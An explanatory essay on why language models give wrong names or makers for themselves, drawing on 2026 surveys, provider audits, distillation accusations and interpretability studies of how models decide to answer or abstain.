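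Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro named the right maker in every answer in this dataset. A newer release can be less accurate than the one before it. DeepSeek V4 Flash was right 96.6 percent of the time, but its successor, V4.1 Flash, was right only 8.4 percent of the time and mostly named OpenAI.

These surveys check only the family or the maker, so a model can get a perfect score without identifying its exact version. If Claude Opus 5.5 said it was Claude 3 Haiku, the surveys would count that answer as correct. On 5 December 2026, Variengien's *LLMs don't know who they are* reported asking the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, again with no system prompt. They got the family right but not the version or the tier, such as Haiku or Opus.

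### The language of the question

In the survey of 190 models, mismatches were rarest in English and most common in Japanese, but the pattern varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, so testing it only in English would have missed them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models never gave wrong names in Chinese but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish.

The March survey had already found several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, that gave a wrong name or maker only when asked in Chinese. Sonnet 4.6 answered that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, when asked for its name, and answered DeepSeek when asked which company had developed it.

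The languages ranked differently in ZenMux's data. Models gave the right maker most often in simplified Chinese (90.7 percent) and least often in Korean (80.7 percent), with English at 87.6 percent. Chinese companies made many of the models in that dataset, which may account for the difference. Tencent's Hy3 preview had the widest gap between languages. It was right 98.2 percent of the time in simplified Chinese and 0.9 percent in French.

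Accuracy can vary even between scripts of the same language. Opus 4.8 answered correctly 67.3 percent of the time when questions were in simplified Chinese, and 99.1 percent of the time when they were in traditional Chinese, the form used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Some of the answers that ZenMux doesn't count as correct are refusals or statements such as "I'm an AI", which are uninformative but don't mislead anyone. GPT-5.5 gave the right maker in only 66.4 percent of its English answers, but it never named another company in any language. If only correct answers were compared, GPT-5.5 in English would look about as unreliable as Opus 4.8 in simplified Chinese.

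### Stable and scattered names

When some models misstate their name, they nearly always give the same wrong one. In the larger survey, about 95 to 100 percent of the wrong names given by Kimi K2, its later version K2-0905, and Kimi K2.5 were Claude. The chat versions of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gave ChatGPT as their wrong name with similar consistency.

Perceptron Mk1 was wrong more often, in 88 percent of its answers, but it gave more than a dozen different names, and the most common one made up less than half of the total. The author suggests that the consistency of a model's answers can show whether it holds a particular identity or lacks one. By that reasoning, Kimi would have a wrong record of its identity, and Perceptron Mk1 would have no usable record.

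Consistency is imperfect evidence for this, partly because the survey sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which can make a moderate preference for "Claude" look like a settled one. Some models are also only partly consistent. In ZenMux's data, more than half of the wrong makers LongCat gave were Anthropic, but the rest were spread over about forty names, including Ford, Zoom and Lenovo. By contrast, nearly all of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's wrong answers named OpenAI.

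When a model consistently gives the same wrong name, people often suspect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is only one of several possible causes, and the counts are not enough to distinguish between them.

### Suggesting a name to the model

The larger survey also tested whether models would accept a wrong name when one was suggested. Each model was asked "Are you ChatGPT?" in English and Chinese, and the same question with Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Grok, Kimi, Mistral and Doubao, leaving out the model's own family.

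Three further questions used the made-up names Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt. These serve the same purpose as the invented Princess Lolita in Schnider's study of amnesic patients. No model has learned from its training text that it is an assistant called Cobalt, so a "yes" to that question indicates a general tendency to agree.

Models most often accepted the suggestion that they were Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Almost none accepted Mistral or Llama. A general tendency to agree cannot explain this difference, since it would have raised the figures for Llama as much as those for Qwen. Suggesting a name seems to work mainly when the model is already somewhat likely to give that name.

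Qwen's lead is odd, because most wrong answers to the open questions named ChatGPT or Claude. Evidently, a model can readily accept a name that it wouldn't give on its own. A screenshot of a model answering "yes" to "Are you Qwen?" is therefore weaker evidence than one of a model naming Qwen unprompted.

### When the label is wrong

Researchers can count a name as false only if they know which model produced the answer. For most models, the larger survey used a single hosting provider and turned off automatic switching to another. It tested two Claude models through several providers to check whether the choice mattered. Each model's rate of wrong names was about the same through Anthropic's own API, OpenRouter's connection to Anthropic, and Amazon's Bedrock. On Google's Vertex, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often (p < 0.01), while Sonnet 4.6 gave them less often, though not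 significantly so. The Opus difference is unexplained, and one significant result in a handful of comparisons is weak evidence that the provider matters.

A provider may also serve a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a way to check this without asking the model who it is. The method asks for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet" and compares them with the usual answers of 94 known models. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time.

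Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one provider's hosted copy of a model. The answers matched the advertised model at 92 of them. Of the other four, one was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off, and two remain unexplained.

The fourth was sold as Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model. When asked its name, it answered Gemma 4, a Google model, in two out of three attempts. The provider also billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which exactly match Gemma 4's counts. Maverick's would have been 15, 40 and 21. When Parikh reported the finding, the provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Within a week OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. Under the two surveys' scoring, "I'm Gemma 4" would have counted as a mismatch, even though it was the correct name for a mislabeled model.

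Such cases seem too rare on OpenRouter to explain the surveys' results. They are a bigger problem among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed a check of which model they served.

Parikh's audit also showed that the token check the surveys used to detect hidden system prompts can miss text. Five models, including GPT-5.5, gave the correct date even though the bill covered only the 11 or 12 tokens of the question, so the date must have reached them without being counted. A model's name could be supplied the same way, so some models may have done well because of text that the check missed.

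### From bare questions to ordinary use

The surveys' rates describe models without a system prompt, so they do not predict what people see in a company's own chat app.

The screening also removed 25 models from the March survey, including Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, because every available provider added hidden instructions. The larger survey excluded 58 models for the same reason, then added ten that the author ran separately.

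Both surveys consist mostly of single questions in new conversations. Errors could be less or more common in longer exchanges, since a model may correct itself or build on a false name it has already given. The author accepts that the March survey detects mainly surface behaviour.

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tests whether models keep a consistent identity when a questioner raises the subject indirectly and follows up on evasive answers. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0 to 82 percent. These figures come from adversarial questioning, so they are not comparable to the 8 percent from plain questions. They also depend entirely on another model's judgments. When Krishna and Jain checked a sample by hand, they found that this judge had been inconsistent in separating direct false claims from hedged ones.

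### Whether the official name is the right standard

Both LessWrong surveys treat the official name as the correct answer. But their author argues in the March post that describing every mismatch as "identity confusion", the term used in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, "likely sets a bad precedent".

The objection depends on what "I" refers to in a sentence like "I'm Claude". It could mean the weights, and Kimi's weights come from Moonshot whatever name the model outputs. It could also mean the persona, the character that appears in the model's replies. A persona is a pattern of behaviour that different weights might largely reproduce.

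The author thinks some personas can move to another model more easily than others. Some that appeared in conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o seem to transfer readily, and these have a stronger claim to remain the same persona after the move. The author gives Claude 3 Opus as an example of a persona closely tied to its original weights. A model that infers it is Claude because its training text contained so much Claude-like writing would be "probably somewhere in between".

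This argument works better for names than for makers. "Anthropic made me" is a claim about which company trained the model, so it is false of Kimi however closely Kimi resembles Claude. The argument also does not help with a model like Perceptron Mk1, whose answers do not settle on one persona. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems model their own identity, allows for such cases and describes some self-models as incoherent or extremely underspecified.

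The argument also assumes that a model which calls itself Claude has something of Claude's persona. An experiment in *models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* gives reason to doubt this. The researchers trained student models on text in which one model imitated another. A classifier that recognises writing styles then rated the students' ordinary writing as closer to the imitated model, by about 11 percentage points. But the students whose writing moved furthest towards the imitated model's style were not more likely to claim its name. If a model can move towards another's style without becoming more likely to claim its name, "I'm Claude" is poor evidence about which persona is present.

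Another drawback of official names is that companies change them. ZenMux lists xAI as the maker of Grok 4.7 and counted as errors two answers that named SpaceXAI together with Cursor, a coding tool. Grok's developer now goes by SpaceXAI, so those answers were at least partly right.

A customer who wants to know whose model they are paying for still needs the official name and maker. The word "confusion" also implies something about the model's internal state, which counting names cannot establish.

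## Where a model's answer about its name comes from

A model generates its own name the way it generates any other word, by assigning a probability to each possible next token after "I'm" and sampling one. The candidates include its official name, ChatGPT, Claude and the names of older versions. Training and context raise or lower each name's probability, and the model gives a wrong answer when it samples a name other than the official one.

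### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone asks an assistant in English who it is. After "I'm", its true name has a score of 4, ChatGPT has 1 and Claude has 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the true name is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{54.6 + 2.7 + 1} \approx 94\%$$

The developer gave the model fewer examples of its name in another language, so the true name scores only 1.5 there and its probability falls to 55 percent. The developer then writes the name into the system prompt. If that adds 5 to the score, the probability rises to 99 percent.

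| Invented case | Scores (true name, ChatGPT, Claude) | True name | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Question in a language with weaker identity training | 1.5, 1, 0 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| Same language, with the name in the system prompt | 6.5, 1, 0 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Only the differences between scores matter. For two names $a$ and $b$,

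$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{(s_a - s_b)/T}$$

Adding 5 to one score at a temperature of 1 therefore multiplies that name's odds against each of the others by about 148.

In the second row, the true name still has the highest score, so the model always gives it at a temperature of zero. A developer who tested only at that setting would miss that the model gives the wrong name 45 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.

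The example treats each name as a single token and leaves out replies such as "I'm an AI assistant" or "I don't know". It also adds up the influences as if they were independent. In a real model they interact, and nobody can determine that a system prompt contributed exactly 5.

### Names from pretraining text

During pretraining, a model learns which names tend to follow phrases like "I am an AI assistant called", so many names already have some probability before the developer does anything about the model's identity. For some time after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, its name was by far the most common. *Some models don't identify with their official name* suggests that early on nearly every model called itself ChatGPT because its training text contained little other evidence of what an AI assistant is. As more assistants appear in the text, this effect should weaken, but the range of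 likely wrong names should grow.

A reader of that post commented that some models trained on text from before 2022 say they are Siri or Alexa if their post-training dialogues gave them no name. The reader included no data. If the claim is right, these names are hard to attribute to distillation, because Siri and Alexa at that time mostly gave short scripted replies that would have been of little use for training a chat model. The names would have come from text about the two assistants.

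A model that gets its version wrong is likely to name an older one, because most public text about a new version, as with Claude Opus 5, appears too late for the model to learn from. But the model can learn the family name from text about every earlier version, which helps explain why models get the family right more often than the version.

When a model gives the wrong name, the details it adds can also be wrong. In the March survey, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash answered that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in April 2024. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, and April was its training data cutoff. The answer seems like a guess assembled from facts about Claude, but one reply isn't enough to tell where those facts came from.

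### Identity examples in post-training

Developers counteract these names by adding sample dialogues about the model's identity to post-training. Training on such a dialogue raises the score of the correct name and lowers the others. The size of the push on the score of name $i$ is proportional to

$$y_i - p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the name's current probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct name and 0 for every other. In the second row of the invented example, the push is +0.45 for the true name, −0.33 for ChatGPT and −0.12 for Claude. In the first row, it is only +0.06 for the true name. Training pushes hardest where the model is most often wrong and has little effect once the right name is already very likely. A small error rate can therefore survive a lot of identity training.

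Few companies publish these dialogues. The Allen Institute for AI does, including those for its 2024 Tülu 3 models. The first stage of post-training for these models used about 939,000 examples, of which only 240, or roughly one in 3,900, were fixed answers to questions about the model and its makers. The same data included about 100,000 conversations that members of the public had with GPT-4.

Identity training can also remove a wrong name quickly. In 2023, users of Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, reported that it seemed to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and sent them to an OpenAI web page when they asked for API details. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and said the two had learned from similar public data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* tested Spark the following year and found that it answered every identity question with the same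 introduction, which named Spark and iFlytek.

iFlytek may have trained the model to do this, or it may have added software that intercepts such questions. Either method would have worked whether or not the original suspicion was right.

The same paper recommends identity training partly because none of the four models it classed as fine-tuned gave a wrong identity, while 7 of the 23 it classed as pretrained did. This is weak evidence, because four models with the pretrained group's error rate would all give the right identity about 23 percent of the time. The paper also classed GPT-4 and Kimi as pretrained, although both had gone through post-training, so the comparison doesn't separate models with identity training from models without it.

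### The language of the question

A model uses the same weights for every language, so training it to give its name in English also affects its answers in Japanese. How much carries over depends on the model, and the developer may have included few or no Japanese examples. The other names a model might give also vary by language, because Chinese text about AI assistants mentions DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Wenxin more often than English text does.

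This would explain why some Claude models give wrong names only in Chinese, and why these names are often Chinese. Google's models did the same earlier. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* cites reports that Gemini Pro called itself Wenxin when people asked in Chinese, and that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, replied that Baidu had developed it.

Weaker identity training in Chinese could produce Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong names without any training on outputs from DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Some people read these answers as evidence that Anthropic trained Claude on DeepSeek's outputs, but a commenter on the March survey called that "extremely unlikely". If every wrong name revealed a source of training text, the Chinese answers would mean that Anthropic had used ChatGPT's outputs as well.

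### The system prompt and the conversation

A name in the system prompt has a strong effect because models learn in pretraining that names recur. A novel that introduces a detective as Harris will probably call him Harris again, and in a transcript that begins by describing an assistant called Kimi, the assistant will probably answer to that name. Anthropic's sample line for developers uses this effect to tell the model its version, which the weights may not contain. When Moonshot removed Kimi K2.5's default system prompt, some users moved from something like the third row of the invented example to the second.

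Supplying a name in the model's context works just as well when the name is false, so a correct answer obtained this way shows only that the model followed its context.

Earlier answers in a conversation have a similar effect. According to one of the reports about Bard, it agreed in Chinese that Baidu had developed it, then denied that Google had, and kept to this when the user switched to English. By then the context contained several statements linking the assistant to Baidu, which made "Baidu" a more likely answer to a question that would probably have produced "Google" in a new conversation.

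Users can also push the answer towards the right name. In *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, some models that had given a wrong name were then asked: what if they were really the model with the official name? Qwen3.5 Plus, which had identified itself with Google, immediately agreed that it was Qwen3.5. Kimi K2.5 said in one run that it would be sceptical, and in another that it would have to take the suggestion seriously because it couldn't inspect its own weights.

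The question that prompted Qwen's correction contained the right name, so the model may have copied it from there or been reminded of a name it had already learned. To tell which happened, the tester would also have to suggest a made-up name, as the larger survey did.

### Text from other models

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* includes a survey of 208 users on what causes a model to give a wrong identity. Thirty percent chose possible plagiarism, 36 percent chose wrong identity information in the training data, and 34 percent chose faults in the model's design or operation.

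Distillation can transfer a name. If a developer trains a model on Claude's conversations and some contain "I'm Claude", each of these is an example of the wrong name for the new model. Suppose this adds 3 to Claude's score in the second row of the invented example, making the scores 1.5, 1 and 3. The model then calls itself Claude 74 percent of the time and gives its true name 16 percent of the time.

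Now suppose the developer never deliberately used Claude's outputs, but its web crawl picked up many conversations with Claude that people had posted online. If those also add 3 to Claude's score, the model gives the same answers. The answers depend only on the final scores, so they don't reveal what contributed to those scores.

Distillation can also leave no trace in the name a model gives. If stronger identity training raises the true name's score to 7, the model from the first case gives its true name 98 percent of the time. A developer could instead replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the text before training. This is easy to do, so a leftover name may mean that the developer was careless or didn't know the text was in the training data.

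### The 2024 study that blamed hallucination

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* was an early attempt to find the cause by experiment. The researchers asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, often in a language other than the main language of the developer's country, and stopped questioning a model once it made an identity error. Seven models did, and nearly two thirds of the errors were about who had created the model.

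The researchers then compared the writing of models that gave a wrong identity with that of the models they had named. They left out one of the seven, Hailuo AI, because it had no API. For the others they used HC3, a collection of questions with answers by people and by ChatGPT. They measured how often each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs, appeared in each model's answers, and calculated the distance between the two sets of frequencies:

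$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i}(p_i - q_i)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of part of speech $i$ in the two models' answers. Versions of the same model were close together; two sizes of GPT-2, for example, were 0.9 apart. Models from different companies were usually further apart. DeepSeek and Yi-34B looked similar at first, but not on other parts of the data. The paper concluded that the models that gave wrong identities were separate models and that the errors came from hallucination, the usual term for false statements that a model generates fluently.

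The first conclusion is reasonable for the models tested. If Yi had been ChatGPT under another name, its answers should have matched ChatGPT's about as closely as two versions of one model match each other. But the test doesn't rule out partial training on another model's text.

Another invented example shows why. Suppose that a model trained only on its developer's own data would use nouns for 25 percent of its words, and that another model uses them for 21 percent. The developer takes 2 percent of its training text from the other model. If style averaged out, nouns would make up 24.92 percent of the new model's words, too small a change for this test to detect. Yet that 2 percent might include most of the dialogues in which someone asks an assistant for its name. The borrowed text could then determine how the model answers that question while barely affecting its grammar.

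The study also assumed from the start that developers were acting in good faith, so it can't be used to rule out bad faith. Its description of bad faith included using another provider's API and falsely claiming the result as one's own, which is close to what American companies now allege. "Hallucination" also describes the kind of error more than its cause, since a model trained on Claude's conversations would be just as wrong to call itself Claude.

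### The accusations of 2026

Direct evidence of distillation comes from the company whose model was allegedly copied. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate method that companies use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objected that these three had distilled Claude covertly and against Anthropic's terms.

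Anthropic said it identified the accused companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and the computer infrastructure behind them. None of the evidence it described depends on what the companies' models call themselves. In Moonshot's case, request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic said it noticed MiniMax's activity before the company released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release.

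In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was by far the largest, and Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Readers can compare the number of exchanges with the names the companies' models gave in the surveys.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Wrong names its models gave |
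|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 (February report); over 12.1 million in 14 days of July (September report) | Mostly ChatGPT or OpenAI |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million (February report); over 23 million from May to July (September report) | Almost always Claude |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million (February report) | The March survey excluded its models because every host added hidden instructions |
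| Alibaba | Over 151 million from May to July (September report) | Several, including Claude and Google's Gemini |

Moonshot fits the suspicion that wrong names reveal distillation, but DeepSeek and Alibaba fit it poorly. The dates weaken the comparison, since the models tested in the March survey can't have learned from the exchanges of May to July. DeepSeek may also have trained its models on older text from ChatGPT, or done more to stop them from using the name Claude. Nobody could have used the names alone to rank these companies by their alleged use of Claude.

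The content of the requests is another reason for caution. Anthropic said the February campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. An answer about a programming error is unlikely to include the assistant's name, so a developer could collect millions of these exchanges with few that contain "I'm Claude".

The dispute became political in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and called this stealing. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

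Xian's dates are good evidence against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs, but they don't rule out the use of outputs from earlier Claude models. Anthropic later said that the campaigns it had traced to particular companies since February targeted its Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot runs to the end of July, so some of them must have come too late for K3.

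Shen reported that several AI experts called the American claims political or reckless. They said the officials had given no justification and that a model's output isn't protected by copyright. The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is theft, so it could be right even if Moonshot had trained on Claude's text.

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American officials' accusations as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) that at the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

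Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's server records. Those records are still the right kind of evidence for who sent requests and how many, but they can't show how much of the resulting text a company used in training, or whether that text gave a particular model its wrong name.

### How much a wrong name proves

A wrong name can still be some evidence of distillation. How much depends on how often it would appear without distillation. If $D$ means that a developer trained a model on Claude's outputs and $N$ means that the model calls itself Claude, then

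$$\frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(\text{not } D \mid N)} = \frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(N \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose, with invented figures again, that 60 percent of models trained on Claude's outputs call themselves Claude at least once in a test, and that 20 percent of other models do. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that a model was distilled from Claude should raise that to about 43 percent if the model calls itself Claude in the test. If 50 percent of other models did the same, the estimate should rise only to about 23 percent. The surveys can't supply the real figures, because developers rarely disclose enough about their training data to sort models into the two groups.

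The strength of the evidence also depends on the name. "ChatGPT" is weak evidence because it has been the most common name for an AI assistant for years. "Claude" was probably stronger evidence when fewer people wrote about it, and it becomes weaker as more of its conversations appear online. An obscure model's name would be stronger evidence, since it is unlikely to appear often in the ordinary web pages a developer collects.

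Some people who tested Kimi K3 reported more specific evidence. It could complete the exact dated identifier that programmers use to request Claude Opus 4.5. They argued that this must have come from records of API use, because chat transcripts don't normally contain the identifier. But programmers also publish code containing these identifiers, and AI developers collect such code for pretraining. The evidence would be stronger if the identifier had never appeared in public.

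Before drawing any conclusion about training, a tester has to make sure that the model named in the answer didn't write it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot relayed customers' requests to Claude, and that DeepSeek did the same with some requests from people using other companies' coding tools. It adds that many of the relayed exchanges came through services that route requests to different companies' models. The LessWrong surveys used such a service for most of their tests. Testers who run the downloaded weights themselves avoid the problem.

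## Why the false answer is not stopped

A model without reliable information about its identity could still avoid giving a false name by answering "I don't know which model I am." It will usually do so if that answer scores higher than any of the names.

Models do decline other kinds of question, though some do so far more often than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and told them they could answer "NA". The models made something up 33.6 percent of the time, but the rate ranged from 0.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 92 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that, when asked about real but little-known people, some models often replied "unknown", while others wrote a confident biography every time.

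### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines a question

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They broke its activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or a famous person. They worked out which features had led to an answer, and checked this by strengthening or weakening those features while the model ran.

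The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and then which sport Michael Jordan plays. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin.

1. In both cases, the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features. The model appears to do this by default, whatever the question.
2. Batkin's name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. The word "sport" also activates features that favour naming a sport, but they are too weak to win. The model apologises and says it can't find a record of him.
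3. Jordan's name activates features specific to him, and these activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. The "known" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The default seems to come from post-training. When the model had to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it produced "pickleball".

Strengthening the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them during the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" in place of "Basketball". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most changes had to be very large to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

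The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, who is less well known, the model said it could not confidently name a paper. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the same "known answer" features as Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

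### Known and unknown names in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

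They then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of names in each group that activate the feature. The best features worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers of the model. A small change to a name could switch which feature it activated. "Michael Jordan" activated the "known" feature and "Michael Joordan" the "unknown" one, and the same happened with *12 Angry Men* and the invented "20 Angry Men".

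To find out whether these features affect answers, the researchers changed the activations at the name while the chat version of the model ran:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original activations, $d$ is the direction associated with the feature, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. Concept injection, a method for testing whether a model can report its own internal states, uses the same kind of addition.

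Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. Gemma normally declined to give a birth date for a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but with the "known" direction added, it said he was a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. When the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

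Attention heads, which move information from one token to another, are part of the explanation. Some of them carry facts about a name to the point where the answer begins. The "unknown" direction makes these heads attend less to the name, so fewer facts reach the answer.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to a recognition signal that already existed.

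The signal had much less influence on Gemma's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B favoured "yes" even for names it had no knowledge of. Adding the "known" or "unknown" direction shifted this preference somewhat, but a user who asked the model whether it knew a name would often have received a wrong answer.

### A signal that is present but too weak

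A model can also contain evidence that a question has no answer and still answer it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Just before a model produced its first token, they compared the highest-scoring token that could begin an ordinary answer with the highest-scoring token that could begin a reply such as "I don't know":

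$$\Delta = s_{\text{answer}} - s_{\text{abstain}}$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. This measure correctly predicted what the model did in 97.6 percent of cases.

$\Delta$ was generally lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did distinguish between the two. But $\Delta$ still favoured an answer for an average of 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 percent in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 percent in Gemma 3 4B.

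The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5 percent. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining tend to act later, when the score for an answer is already high. Moderately strengthening the later group lowered the rate of false answers to unanswerable questions from about 30 to 20 percent, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32 to about 42 percent. Simply making a model more cautious would therefore lose many correct answers.

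A small separate program that read the components individually decided correctly whether to answer 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent when the researchers used $\Delta$ alone. It wrongly declined only 13 percent of answerable questions. Some of the evidence that a question is unanswerable is therefore present in the model but lost when the components' effects are added into a final score.

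### Why a question about the model itself may seem familiar

None of these experiments asked models about themselves, but they suggest that a question about a model's own identity may resemble the question about Karpathy. The name "Claude" is very familiar from training text, so "Which version of Claude are you?" may activate "known entity" features and suppress the "can't answer" features, even if the model has no information about its version. More speculatively, a question without a name, such as "Which model are you?", could have the same effect if the model treats the assistant in the conversation as a familiar character.

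The hypothesis would explain why models often get their family right and their version wrong, and why they give a specific wrong version instead of saying they don't know. GPT-5 nano rejected 99.5 percent of the invented microbes, but a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that it kept calling itself GPT-4. This comparison is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the forum post is a single report and the microbe questions explicitly offered "NA" as an answer.

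Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Researchers could run one by measuring the "known entity" features while a model answers a question about its version, and then weakening them. If the hypothesis is right, the model should then answer "I don't know" more often. Researchers would also need to ask the model about the version of an obscure assistant, a question it should decline to answer without any intervention.

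Another possible explanation is that identity examples in post-training consist almost entirely of confident answers, like the fixed replies in the Tülu 3 data. A model trained on them could learn to always answer this kind of question, whether or not anything seems familiar.

Some models may also have learned a wrong name thoroughly. A familiarity check detects missing information, so it would not catch a wrong name that the model strongly associates with itself, such as "Claude". Patients who accept a description of an ordinary working day as an account of yesterday fail to notice a gap for a similar reason. The hypothesis therefore fits wrong version numbers better than it fits Kimi K2.5, which almost always gave the same wrong name.

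### Why training and testing favour a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at OpenAI, argues that developers' methods encourage models to guess. In the opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

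Part of their argument concerns pretraining. Suppose a model could generate only true statements about birthdays. Someone could then use it to separate true birthdays from false ones, by checking which statements it considers probable. If the training text doesn't make it possible to separate them, the model can't reliably generate true ones either. Kalai and colleagues turn this into an approximate lower limit:

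$$\text{error rate when generating} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when classifying}$$

The classification test contains equal numbers of true and false statements, so a model that guesses is wrong half the time. For facts that a model can't learn at all, the lower bound on the rate of generated errors therefore approaches 100 percent. The formula assumes that possible false answers greatly outnumber true ones, and that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, as they tend to be after pretraining.

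A related result is that a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong if 20 percent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times. By the same reasoning, an established family name such as Claude is easy to learn, like a capital, but a new version's name is harder to learn than a birthday because it is usually missing from the text.

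Post-training should correct such errors by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing every time earns it about 10 points and produces about 90 false answers, while answering "I don't know" every time earns it nothing.

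A penalty for mistakes changes the result. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is right, and each wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The tester can therefore choose the confidence level above which answering is worthwhile.

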